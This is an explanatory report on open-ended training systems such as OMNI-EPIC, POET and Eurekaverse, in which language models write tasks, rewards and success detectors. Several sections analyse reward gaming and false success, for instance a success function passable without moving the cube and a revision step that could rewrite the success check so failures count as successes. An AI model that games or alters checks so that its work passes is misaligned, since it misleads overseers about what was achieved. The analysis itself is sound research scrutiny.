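# Open-ended task generation with model-written rewards and success detectors

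## What open-ended task generation is, and the terms it uses

Open-ended task generation is a way of training an artificial agent in which a program keeps producing new tasks for the agent to learn, with no fixed list or planned end. In most machine learning, people choose the task, such as playing a game or controlling a simulated robot, and an algorithm learns to do it well. In an open-ended system, the algorithm also chooses the next task. In recent systems, a large language model does much of this work by describing a task in English, writing the simulated world as code, and writing the test for whether the agent succeeded.

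One example is enough to introduce most of the terms. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the program that a language model wrote for the task of pushing a cube into a target zone. The cube is 2 metres wide, weighs 5 kilograms and starts at a random spot on a platform 50 metres square. The zone has a radius of 3 metres and is at another random spot.

The *agent* makes the decisions. Here it is the controller of a small simulated robot that can drive forward or backward, turn either way, jump, or do nothing. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, here the platform, the cube, the zone and the physics that governs them. At each time step the agent receives an observation (joint positions and speeds, plus a small camera image) and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training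 changes that rule. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. A *termination* condition ends the episode early. In the cube task, this happens when the robot falls off the platform or the cube reaches the zone.

Training also needs a number to increase. The *reward function* supplies one at every step. In the standard formulation, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, set out, the agent's goal is the largest expected *return*, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

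$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. For the cube task, the language model wrote a reward with four terms. The robot earns 1 point for each step it survives, an amount proportional to how much closer it has come to the cube, an amount proportional to how much closer the cube has come to the zone, and 10 points when the cube is inside the zone.

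A *success detector* decides whether the agent completed the task. It can be a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) or a piece of code, which this report calls a *success function*. The success function for the cube checks whether it is less than 3 metres from the centre of the zone. A *curriculum* is the order in which the agent meets its tasks. A robot that cannot yet steer will learn little from a task with a cube and a distant target, so a sensible curriculum might begin with driving to a mark on the floor.

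### Why reward and success are usually separate

Sometimes the success test itself serves as the reward. In the block-pushing task in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), the reward is 0 whenever the block is within 5 centimetres of its goal and −1 at every other step. This reward cannot diverge from the success test because the two are the same. But a robot that has never brought the block to the goal learns almost nothing from it, because it receives −1 at every step, whether it misses narrowly or by a wide margin.

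Andrychowicz and colleagues used a toy puzzle to show how fast this difficulty grows. The agent faces a row of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target pattern. A standard learning algorithm solved it only up to 13 bits. At 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so in practice the agent will never reach the target by chance.

The usual remedy is to *shape* the reward by adding terms for partial progress. In the bit puzzle, a reward that rises as the row gets closer to the target removes the problem. But shaping has drawbacks. "Hindsight Experience Replay" cites a brick-stacking robot whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated terms, and it describes shaped rewards as often "a compromise on the metric we truly care about". Its method keeps the success-only reward and replays each failed attempt as though its end state had been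 the goal. With this method, the same algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 50 bits. This works when one goal can stand in for another, as with target positions on a table. It probably fits less well with a task that a language model has just invented in prose.

In OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues had the language model write both the success function and the reward function. They illustrate the difference with the task "run forward". The success function checks whether the robot's position along the x-axis has passed a threshold. The reward function should encourage speed along that axis and cyclic joint movements that resemble natural running. A robot that pumped its legs on the spot might collect some reward, but it would still fail the position check.

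They add that the success function is less open to *gaming* (behaviour that earns reward, or a success verdict from the detector, without doing the described task) because it has no effect on how the agent learns. This holds for a single round of training, where the optimiser doesn't use the verdict. The argument is weaker over a long run, where verdicts determine which tasks the system keeps and builds on. A separate test also offers little protection when one model writes both the reward function and the success function and misinterprets the task the same way in each.

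### What open-ended learning aims at

The larger ambition behind this research is general intelligence. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argued for algorithms that endlessly generate both challenging environments and agents that solve them, expecting general intelligence to eventually emerge as the solution to some of those environments. His model is natural evolution, where each solution opens a new niche. For example, gazelles make cheetahs possible, and cheetahs provide a home for microbes.

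Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned the idea into a definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be tasks, policies or designs. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's prediction error on artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is *novel* if a harder-to-predict artifact always lies further ahead:

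$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is *learnable* if a longer history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system meets both conditions, novelty and learnability. Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. The observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then finds nothing new, so the television fails the novelty condition. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, every switch brings something new, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the television fails the learnability condition.

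Whether tasks are novel and learnable depends on the observer, and the observer's choice of what to predict determines what counts as interesting. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers because the aim is to produce things of value to people. Neither novelty nor learnability requires the success tests to be correct, so a stream of tasks could meet both conditions even if many of its success detectors gave wrong results.

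### From POET to OMNI-EPIC

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system that generates environments and trains agents on them in the same run. A two-legged walker crosses a two-dimensional obstacle course defined by five properties: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and surface roughness. POET copies an existing course, changes some of these values, and keeps the new course only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy. It also tries agents from one course on another, since a skill learned on one sometimes helps with a different one. Wang and colleagues argue for this approach because the stepping stones to a hard task often look nothing like the task, so people cannot plan the route in advance.

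People still wrote the reward and the test for a solved course, and the five properties limited what the world could contain. Clune, who co-authored POET, pointed out that it could never produce a door, a tire swing or a game of chess. He proposed calling an environment encoding *Darwin Complete* if it can create any possible learning environment, by analogy with Turing-complete computers, which can run any computation. *Enhanced POET* (2020) developed the algorithm further, but Faldor and colleagues also count it among the methods that rely on task distributions people defined beforehand.

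In a larger space of tasks, most of what an agent could learn is not worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to sort interesting tasks from boring ones. Its main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of the game Minecraft, with 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, 90 that they considered boring and 1,023 that they treated as impossible for the agent. A conventional curriculum favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing. The language model then marked the boring tasks, and the system cut their sampling weight to a thousandth. Agents trained this way learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, against 9 with the conventional curriculum alone. The sorting was not very hard, since most of the tests relied on boring tasks of the form "collect N wood", but the result held up when the researchers used synonyms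 and compound tasks instead.

In those experiments the model chose tasks from a given set. In a smaller OMNI experiment, set in a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed new tasks and wrote the completion check for each one as a list of object states, such as an apple that is first picked up and then put down. The kitchen's set of objects and available actions stayed fixed.

OMNI-EPIC removed much of that restriction. Its language model writes the environment as Python code, including the objects, their movements, the reward, the termination condition and the success function. Faldor and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They do not claim that it is Darwin Complete. Python could in principle express any computable environment, but their implementation writes code for only one physics simulator, PyBullet, so it has that simulator's limits.

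### Three translations in which intent can be lost

In this kind of system, a person's purpose is translated three times before it reaches the agent, and any one of those translations can fail even when the other two succeed.

The first runs from purpose to task description. Someone may want a robot that can put objects where people need them. "Push a cube into a target zone" describes part of that, but leaves open whether the cube must stay there or whether the robot may knock other things over on the way. The two cube tasks printed in OMNI-EPIC differ on such details. One description requires the cube to be entirely within the zone and ends the episode when it arrives, while the other requires only that the robot push the cube into the zone, and lets the episode continue. In OMNI-EPIC, the model writes all the descriptions after the first few, so the purpose can shape them only through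 a prompt, some example tasks, and whatever the model learned about human interests from its training text. If a description is a poor version of what people wanted, a success function that matches it perfectly will not reveal the problem.

The second translation turns the description into code. "Into the zone" has to become a comparison between numbers, so someone or something must choose the object, the point on it to measure from, the moment to measure and the threshold. This step can easily lose part of the description. In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 wrote a three-stage check for the task "Slice the potato with the knife". The stages were that the potato is visible, the knife is visible and the potato is sliced, so the check doesn't require the agent to use the knife. A reader can find this kind of loss by comparing the sentence with the code, without training anything.

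From code to learned behaviour is the last step, and it can fail even when people wrote the code with care. POET's reward per step was

$$r = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if the robot falls} \\ 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{hull angle} - 0.00035\,\text{torque} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta x$ is forward progress, the hull is the walker's body and torque is the effort of its motors. When Wang and colleagues trained fresh agents directly on three of the hard courses that POET had produced, the agents walked as far as a difficult obstacle and froze. Standing still avoided the 100-point penalty. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. A solved course required 230 points and arrival at the far end, so the success test correctly returned no for all of them. The reward described walking reasonably well; training found a way to earn a little of it without crossing anything.

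### False success and false failure

A success detector can be wrong in two ways. A *false success* occurs when it reports success on a task that the agent did not do. For example, the success function in the second of the two printed cube tasks measures the distance to the zone from the robot, when it should measure from the cube. The robot could leave the cube where it was, drive into the zone alone and pass.

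A *false failure* is a "no" verdict on a task that the agent completed, or on one that was impossible as coded. If the function required the cube's centre to be within 5 centimetres of the zone's centre, a robot that pushed the cube well inside the circle, but not that close to its centre, would fail. If the code made the cube too heavy for the robot to move, every attempt would fail, and the verdicts would not show how well the agent can learn to push things.

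OMNI-EPIC and similar systems keep an *archive* of tasks marked learned or failed and use it to propose new ones, so the two errors affect later tasks differently. A false success may lead to tasks that assume a skill the agent doesn't have, while a false failure may lead the task generator to avoid tasks that the agent could already do, or could have learned if the code had allowed it.

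## Running the full loop: how OMNI-EPIC works

OMNI-EPIC starts from three task descriptions: cross a rainbow-coloured bridge with 2-metre gaps, climb a flight of ten stairs, and kick a ball into a goal. It trains an agent from scratch on each, then repeats one cycle until computing time runs out. The table shows the steps of that cycle with the settings Faldor and colleagues used. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, in versions from the first half of 2024.

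| Step | Component | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Text-embedding model | One archived task, picked at random | The most similar tasks: five learned, five failed |
| Propose | Claude 3 Opus | Those ten tasks with their code | A task description |
| Write code | Claude 3 Opus | The description and five worked examples | Environment code, reward function and success function |
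| Repair | Claude 3 Opus | Code that crashed, with the error message | Corrected code, in up to five tries |
| Judge interest | GPT-4o | The new task and the ten most similar archived tasks | Yes or no |
| Train | DreamerV3 | The environment and the policy of the most similar learned task | A new policy |
| Check | `get_success` | The state of the simulated world | Yes or no |
| Revise | GPT-4o | A task that the agent failed to learn | Modified environment code, once |

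### From the archive to a new description

Each entry in the archive holds a description and the matching code. An embedding model converts the two together into a vector, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts. The system picks one entry at random and ranks the others by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

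OMNI-EPIC retrieves only ten tasks partly because the whole archive would not fit into the model's prompt. Faldor and colleagues also suggest that seeing only part of the archive might help the model's creativity, as not knowing all earlier work may help scientists. They chose the most similar tasks over the most different ones so that the model could use them as stepping stones.

Claude then proposes a task that should be both learnable and interesting. A learnable task is not too difficult given what the robot has already learned, realistic for its body, and possible in the simulator. A task counts as interesting if it is new compared with the learned tasks, useful to people, or creative. The robot can push things but cannot grab, carry or stack them, so the prompt rules out tasks that need those abilities. It also rules out mazes and requires designs that do no harm to humans and fit human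 values and ethics.

In one early generated task, two platforms stand 20 metres apart, joined by a bridge of five segments that rise and fall by a metre every two seconds, each slightly out of step with the one before. The agent has to time its jumps to reach the far platform. The task description also includes the rewards, in words, and the conditions for ending the episode, so Claude has already made many of the design decisions before it writes any code.

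Both language models ran at temperature 0, where a model almost always gives the same output for the same input. So most of the variety in a run must come from the random pick at the start of the cycle and from what the agents happened to learn.

### Writing, repairing and judging the environment

Next, Claude turns the description into a Python class with five required functions. `reset` puts the robot and objects in their starting places. `step` advances the physics and anything that moves by itself, such as the bridge segments. `get_task_rewards` returns the reward in named parts, each between −10 and 10, and `get_terminated` ends the episode. The last, `get_success`, is the success function.

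Even a simple description can contain a mistake that the code has to resolve. The moving bridge is supposed to have five 3-metre segments, but the gap between the platforms is 17 metres, so 2 metres would stay uncovered. The code divides 17 by five and makes each segment 3.4 metres long. This change is harmless and probably matches what was intended. But no later step is meant to check the code against the description, so a harmful change could get through just as easily.

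If the code crashes, the repair step gives Claude the error message and has it try again, up to five times. If the code still crashes, the system drops the task and proposes another. This step removes programs that cannot run, but not programs that run and simulate the wrong thing.

The next step is the interest judge, which Faldor and colleagues call a post-generation model of interestingness. The model that proposed the task was given only tasks close to a random pick, so its proposal may duplicate something elsewhere in the archive. The judge is given the ten tasks closest to the new one, so it is better placed to detect duplicates. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. They also rely on the common assumption that evaluating a proposal is easier for a language model than producing a good one.

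The bar for accepting a task is low, since GPT-4o should accept one that meets any of five criteria: being novel, being creative or surprising, being fun to watch, being useful to people, or not being too easy for the robot. In the run that the paper prints in full, the judge rejected one task. That run also contains the two cube tasks described earlier, which have the same arena size, cube and target radius. Either the judge accepted a near copy, or the second task was a revision of the first and didn't count as new.

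With a stricter judge, though, the generator could keep cycling between kinds of task that the judge always rejects. Faldor and colleagues consider this unlikely but do not rule it out.

### Training a specialist and filing the result

The robot then trains on the task, which is the computationally heavy step. It is a simulated R2D2, the wheeled robot from *Star Wars*, with the six actions described earlier. It learns with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of the environment and trains the policy largely on that model's predictions. Training ran for 2 million time steps per task, which took about an hour on two GPUs and 32 CPU cores. The discount factor was 0.997, so a reward's weight halves for roughly every 230 steps it lies in the future.

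OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for every task. Each new agent starts with the policy from the learned task whose embedding is closest to the new one. For example, after an agent had learned to cross the moving bridge, Claude designed a harder bridge that combined moving segments with gaps, and a new agent learned to cross it starting from the earlier policy. The trained agents can still be quite narrow. Faldor and colleagues mention that an agent trained on one set of colours may do badly in an otherwise identical world with different colours.

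After training, `get_success` checks whether the robot completed the task. Faldor and colleagues also considered having a vision-language model judge success from snapshots of the robot, but found in preliminary tests that the available models were not accurate enough. Their settings table lists GPT-4o as the success detector, but according to the text, Claude writes `get_success` along with the rest of the environment. The table entry may be left over from the vision-language version.

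If the agent is judged successful, the task enters the archive as learned and its policy becomes available to later agents. If not, the system revises the environment once to make learning easier, for instance by changing the reward function or simplifying the world, and trains again. If the agent fails again, the task enters the archive as failed. Faldor and colleagues describe nothing that prevents the revision from also changing `get_success`, so a failure could become a success without the agent learning anything more.

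### Two hundred tasks without training

Faldor and colleagues ran the first experiment without training any agents. For 200 iterations, they assumed that an agent had solved every task, so they could generate far more tasks than they could have trained agents on.

The descriptions are varied. In one region of the resulting map, the robot kicks balls into goals, at first with nothing in the way and later past moving obstacles. In other regions, it delivers objects or crosses difficult terrain. The tasks include a search-and-rescue mission in a two-storey building with eight rooms, a restaurant where the robot lays and clears tables, and an arena where it must dodge foam balls for two minutes. Within one niche, the robot always fetches an object and brings it back, but it may do so outdoors, in connected rooms or on two levels joined by a ramp.

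Every task in this run counted as solved, so the run shows what the language model can propose when its list of failures is empty. Several of the printed tasks would have been hopeless for this robot. They require it to pick up bricks and planks on a construction site, stack dishes, lift coloured cubes off a conveyor belt, and carry a ball that is too heavy to push all the way. The prompt printed in the paper rules out all of these skills. The construction-site code counts a piece of debris as picked up once the robot touches it, which replaces an impossible action with an easy one.

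Faldor and colleagues also stress how much the tasks differ from the three seeds. The seeds contain nothing that moves by itself, while many later tasks have moving platforms, buttons and levers. But the model's prompts also draw on worked examples, including a boat that starts moving when the robot presses a button and a door that opens when the robot touches a lever, so the model probably produced some of the apparent invention by recombining those examples.

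The OMNI-EPIC paper raises a related doubt about whether Claude was reproducing environments from its training data. An online search found none of the same environments, but the paper says the possibility remains.

### Five runs with training

For the second experiment, Faldor and colleagues ran the complete loop five times from the same three seeds. These runs were much shorter and went in clearly different directions. In the run the paper describes in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the interest judge rejected 1. Success functions generated by the loop itself determined the 16 successes and all the success counts below. In a study with 50 people, human judgements agreed with the functions' results 72.7% of the time.

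The run gives some signs that the system adapts to failure. One agent could not learn to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and the next few platform tasks involved no pushing. Pushing returned later in the two cube tasks, but on a stationary floor. After another agent failed to get through an obstacle course, the system produced one with the same objective and fewer obstacles.

A person designing a curriculum might do the same, but a few tasks from one run cannot show why the language model chose them. The controls and ablations are better evidence.

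### Measuring diversity and progress

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with two reduced versions of itself. One has no archive. The other, which they call "Learning Progress Only", keeps the archive but drops both the prompt's request for interesting tasks and the interest judge.

To measure diversity, the researchers embedded every task from all three systems, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, and divided the space into a 50-by-50 grid. A system's score is the number of cells that contain at least one of its tasks. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than either control, and did so on coarser grids too.

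The OMNI-EPIC paper reports this difference as statistically significant (p < 0.05) using the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rank order of two groups of results. But each system was run only three times. Even if all three OMNI-EPIC runs beat all three runs of a control, that ordering would occur by chance 1 time in 20, so an exact test on three scores per side cannot give a p-value below 0.05. The reported value probably comes from an approximate version of the test, or from more data than the final scores.

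The runs behind this comparison also involved no training. Grid coverage measures how much the task texts differ, so an impossible task can fill a cell just as a good one can. When the researchers applied the same measure to the short runs with training, the trend was similar but not always significant, which they attribute to the runs being short.

The second measure counts only tasks that agents solved. It builds on the *accumulated number of novel environments created and solved* (ANNECS), which *Enhanced POET* introduced to track whether a system was still producing anything new when nobody could say in advance what it should produce. A new environment counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when tested against all the agents from the run so far, including archived ones, and if the system eventually solves it. The first condition excludes challenges that existing agents can already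 handle, and the second excludes impossible ones.

ANNECS-OMNI, which Faldor and colleagues introduced, adds a third condition. A language model must consider the task interesting compared with the tasks already solved. If $c_i$, $s_i$ and $m_i$ are each 1 when environment $i$ meets the difficulty, solution and interest conditions, and 0 otherwise, then after $n$ environments

$$\text{ANNECS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, s_i \qquad\qquad \text{ANNECS-OMNI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, s_i\, m_i$$

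Over five runs with training, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both controls on ANNECS-OMNI. It also beat both on plain ANNECS, so its lead doesn't depend on the added third condition. That condition could favour OMNI-EPIC over the "Learning Progress Only" control, because only OMNI-EPIC has already removed uninteresting tasks with a similar question. It made no difference to OMNI-EPIC's own score, since the language model rated every task OMNI-EPIC had learned as interesting.

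A larger concern is how "solved" is defined. The POET experiments applied one human-written test to every course, whereas in OMNI-EPIC $s_i$ comes from a different model-written function for each task. A task could add a point because its success function is broken and always returns yes, or because the agent completed it by accident. ANNECS was meant to exclude unsolvable challenges from the count, which it can do only if the values of $s_i$ are correct.

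Faldor and colleagues emphasise that the ANNECS-OMNI curve kept rising for as long as their resources allowed them to run the system, and call this a new high watermark for the field. The count can never fall, so stalling would show up as a plateau, which can take a long time to appear. When *Enhanced POET* compared the original POET with its successor, the two curves looked alike at first. The original's curve flattened only after about 20,000 iterations, when its few types of obstacle had stopped yielding anything new. The successor's kept rising through all 60,000, in runs that took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. A POET iteration is a much smaller unit than an OMNI-EPIC task, so the two counts are not directly comparable. But a run of a couple of dozen tasks is too short to show that OMNI-EPIC will not stall.

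### Which parts of the loop matter

The most careful ablation tests the effect of inherited policies. Faldor and colleagues ran OMNI-EPIC five times on 25 tasks and compared it with agents that started from scratch, giving every agent 2 million steps on its task. The median success rate was 63.2% (confidence interval 42.1 to 69.5) with inherited policies and 36.8% (31.6 to 53.7) from scratch.

The intervals overlap, but the difference is large. Bad success functions also affect this comparison less than the others, because the agents trained from scratch worked on the same generated tasks and were judged by the same functions. They could still skew the result, since an agent that can already drive well may be more likely to trigger a false success by accident.

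The comparison also somewhat favors inheritance because an inherited policy has already trained on every earlier task in its line of descent, so its total training is longer. The system also chose the tasks to suit agents with the skills learned from those earlier tasks. The main finding, that skills from one generated task help with the next, still holds, but the gap does not measure differences in learning speed for the same total training.

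As the runs went on, agents learned a smaller share of the tasks they attempted, and the gap between inherited and fresh policies widened. Faldor and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks were getting harder. The widening gap supports their interpretation more clearly than the falling share does. The share could also fall because more complicated descriptions lead to more faulty code, but neither kind of agent can learn a task that is impossible as coded, so such tasks should narrow the gap.

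Three further ablations changed what the task generator sees. The paper reports one run of each and compares it with the run in which agents learned 16 tasks:

- With examples drawn uniformly from the archive instead of by similarity, agents learned 5 tasks.
- Without failed examples in the prompt, they learned 7.
- Without any mention of learnability in the prompt, they learned none.

When the model could not see past failures, it proposed similar tasks again. Faldor and colleagues say the agent had failed at those tasks because of an unsuitable reward function or an incorrectly configured environment. The list of failed tasks therefore mixes tasks that were too hard for the robot with tasks that failed because of mistakes in the code, and the prompt does not label which are which.

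The last result looks the most dramatic but is the hardest to interpret, because the prompt for that run changed in two ways. It dropped the request for learnable tasks, and it added a request for rich environments with many diverse objects and terrains. A small robot with an hour of training would struggle in such environments anyway. The zero shows that a language model asked for ambitious environments will propose tasks beyond what the agent can do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the request for learnable tasks.

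All three would be more convincing with repeated runs, because success rates varied so much between runs of the full system. The drops from 16 to 5 and 7 are large enough that similar examples and past failures probably help. How much they help is uncertain, especially since each run produced its own tasks and success functions, and some may have been easier to satisfy than others.

### One agent for many tasks

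The archive at the end of a run contains many policies, but the experiments don't test whether any of them can handle a task it wasn't trained on, and Faldor and colleagues don't claim that their agents can generalise. They argue that a curriculum of this kind should make it feasible to train a generalist, but say that their laboratory lacked the resources to try.

The evidence is also limited to the PyBullet simulator. OMNI-EPIC trained a second robot in it, a four-legged "Ant" with eight continuous motor controls instead of R2D2's six buttons, and the Ant completed several generated tasks. This suggests the method doesn't depend on one body. A different simulator or a physical robot would be a harder test, because `get_success` can read exact positions and contacts from PyBullet that a camera cannot supply.

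Two of OMNI-EPIC's authors have since worked on the single-agent problem. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) write that earlier methods of generating environments as code treat them as "disjoint challenges". Their system, DiCode, trains one agent on a sequence of generated levels meant to prepare it for Craftax, a fixed game of gathering, crafting and fighting. A language model writes code that changes the starting world and some of the rules, and it sets each level's goal by combining achievements that already exist in the game. The agent spends a fifth of its simulation time in the original game, and its results there go into the prompt for the next level.

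The model does not write the reward in DiCode. A generated level uses the game's own reward, except for achievements that the agent already has at the start, and adds a bonus when the agent reaches the level's goal. The bonus in training cycle $t$ is

$$B_t = \max(d,\ 2R_{t-1})$$

where $R_{t-1}$ is the agent's expected return in the original game during the previous cycle and $d$ is a fixed minimum. It grows with the agent's ability so that the goal stays worth pursuing. Mitsides and colleagues explain that without it the agent collects the easy rewards, such as those for eating, and ignores what the level was designed to teach. The language model then cannot tell a level that is too hard from one that the agent is ignoring, and it adjusts the curriculum on false information. OMNI-EPIC's failed list has much the same ambiguity.

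DiCode's agent achieved a mean return 17% higher than the best competing method and won some late-game fights in which earlier methods had a success rate of zero. One agent can therefore learn from a long series of model-written environments, at least when people have fixed the game, the basic reward and the list of possible achievements. Neither paper tests whether one agent could do the same with OMNI-EPIC's freer tasks, where the model also writes the reward and the success function.

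## Choosing which parts the model writes

Most related systems leave less to the language model than OMNI-EPIC does. Anyone building such a training loop has to decide early which parts the model will write and which parts people will write. That decision limits the tasks the system can produce and determines how much someone has to check.

Four other systems divide the work differently. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the model writes only the reward. In Eurekaverse, built by a closely related team, the model writes the terrain and goal positions, while people supply a fixed reward (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*). In DiCode, which Mitsides and colleagues built around the game Craftax, the model writes the starting world and picks a goal from a list. In part of the work on *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind,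 2025), an agent that plays video games, Google's Gemini models both set the tasks and score the attempts.

| System | Goal | World | Reward | Success detector | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | People | People | GPT-4 | People: a fitness measure for each task | The same fitness measure |
| Eurekaverse | People ask for eight points in order; GPT-4o places the points | GPT-4o: terrain heights | People | People: a count of points reached | 20 courses designed by people, then a real robot |
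| DiCode | Qwen3, from the game's achievements | Qwen3, inside the game's engine | People | People: a check of achievements | New worlds in the original game |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini | A commercial game, or a world model | Gemini: a score from 0 to 100 | Gemini: a score of 50 or more | Fixed tasks scored by Gemini; progress in the game under human instruction |
| OMNI-EPIC | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus, in PyBullet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | None separate from its own success functions |

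If every task shares a part, people can check that part once. A Eurekaverse run generates about 400 obstacle courses, and the same human-written code counts the goals reached on all of them. In OMNI-EPIC, 400 tasks would have 400 success functions, and each could contain a different error.

### Eurekaverse: obstacle courses as code

Eurekaverse trains a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, to cross courses of boxes, gaps, ramps and stairs. The robot is about 65 centimetres long and 40 centimetres tall. For each course, GPT-4o writes a Python function that takes a difficulty between 0 and 1 and returns a height field and a list of eight positions that the robot must reach in order. The height field is a grid of ground heights, one every 5 centimetres, covering 12 by 4 metres. Each grid point has only one height, so a course cannot contain a tunnel or an overhang.

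Liang and colleagues took the simulator and training set-up from an earlier robot-parkour project. The reward increases when the robot moves at the right speed and heads towards the next goal. It decreases for abrupt actions, high motor torque and feet placed too near the edge of an obstacle. The reward is the same for every course and every method they compare, except in a short first stage, when the robot learns to walk with a few extra reward terms.

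The prompt includes a worked example, written by people, in which the robot jumps across six platforms in a pit 1 metre deep. According to a comment in the code, without the pit the robot could just jump down and climb back up. People closed off this shortcut by changing the environment instead of the reward.

After GPT-4o has written an initial set of courses, the system repeats this cycle for five rounds:

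1. Eight policies train in parallel for 2,000 updates, each on its own ten courses.
2. Each policy then attempts every course generated so far in the run, and the system ranks the policies by how well they do.
3. GPT-4o receives the courses on which the best policy trained, with statistics on how the training went, and writes a new version of each. It does this eight times over, so that every policy in the next round has its own set.
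4. The next eight policies start from the best policies of this round.

A full run takes about 24 hours on eight GPUs, and the calls to GPT-4o cost about $15.

The statistics in step 3 include the number of goals reached, the value of each reward term before and after training, and the terrain heights along the direct path between goals. If the robot reached more than 80% of the goals, Eurekaverse prompts GPT-4o to write a harder course. If it reached fewer than 20%, Eurekaverse prompts GPT-4o to write an easier one and check that the obstacles are feasible. In between, GPT-4o is told to keep the difficulty the same and change the obstacles. Eurekaverse thus has the model rewrite courses that are too hard or too easy, which POET discarded. However, the two thresholds are only instructions in the prompt, and no code checks that a course meant to be harder actually is.

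Each round also has a second curriculum, written by humans. Every course comes in ten difficulty levels, and the simulated robots start on the easy ones. A robot moves up a level when it reaches at least 80% of the goals and down when it reaches fewer than 40%. Even a hard course has an easy version if the function uses its difficulty setting properly, so GPT-4o doesn't have to get the difficulty exactly right.

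The ranking in step 2 can be written as

$$\pi^{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{\pi_i} F(\pi_i, \Theta_{\text{proxy}})$$

where $\pi_i$ is one of the eight policies, $\Theta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the set of all courses generated so far, and $F$ measures performance on them. The generated courses stand in for the unseen courses on which the robot will eventually be tested. Liang and colleagues found that the winner on the generated courses was nearly always the winner on the unseen ones too. To allow for the exceptions, they use what they call soft selection. Each new training run starts from the best policy with probability 0.75 and from the second best with probability 0.25, so on average six of the eight runs start from the best and two from the runner-up.

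### What can still go wrong with a fixed reward

Before a course goes into training, the system checks that its program runs, that no point is higher than 3 metres, and that the height difference between goals is below 0.8 metres, twice the robot's standing height. Just over half of GPT-4o's courses pass. Common mistakes include heights in the wrong units, positions outside the grid, and calls to functions that GPT-4o didn't write. Human-written code fixes some smaller problems without another attempt from the model, by moving stray goals back onto the course, flattening the starting area and widening obstacles that are too thin.

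These checks catch crashes and absurd heights but miss other impossible courses. For example, neither height limit restricts gap width, so two platforms of equal height with a 3-metre pit between them would pass. The longest jump Liang and colleagues report for the real robot is 75 centimetres.

One of GPT-4o's courses, printed in full in the paper, contains one mistake that the checks would catch and others that they would miss. The course is described as a series of ramps for the robot to climb and descend. At the highest difficulty, the code sets seven ramps of 3 metres each, a total of 21 metres, but only 10 metres remain after the starting area. The program would try to write outside the grid and crash. Under the code's formulas, the course runs out of space at any difficulty above about 0.2.

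The program runs at the lower difficulties, but the course doesn't quite match its description. Each descending ramp should begin at the top of the ramp before it. In the code it begins at ground level and slopes down into a trench, so the robot meets a drop at one end and a step up at the other. These steps are between 10 and 18 centimetres high, which the robot can probably manage. The ramps are also only 1 metre wide and stand on flat ground with no pit around them, so a robot could leave a ramp and walk some of the way beside it.

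GPT-4o cannot change the reward formula, which people fixed, but it still influences the reward by choosing where the goals go, because the formula rewards the robot for moving towards the next goal. Suppose GPT-4o placed all eight goals on clear ground beside a row of boxes. The robot could earn a high reward and reach every goal without climbing anything. The system would record a perfect result and prompt GPT-4o for a harder course, and GPT-4o might make the boxes taller while the robot kept walking past them. Judged against the course's description, this would be a false success, even though the code that counts goals had worked correctly.

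Misplaced goals can also make a course impossible. If the third goal lies beyond a gap that the robot can't jump, the robot can never reach more than two of the eight goals, because it has to reach them in order. That is 25%, just above the threshold for an easier course, so the prompt would call for a variation of the same difficulty. The prompt also includes an instruction to change or remove an obstacle on which the robot seems stuck, but GPT-4o would have to infer from the statistics that the robot is stuck, since it gets no images of the course.

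A course that is trivial or impossible for all eight policies does limited damage, because it adds the same amount to each policy's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. It still wastes training time and gives GPT-4o misleading feedback. A course with a way around its obstacles could do more harm, because it could favour a policy that is good at avoiding obstacles over one good at crossing them.

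### Results in simulation and on the robot

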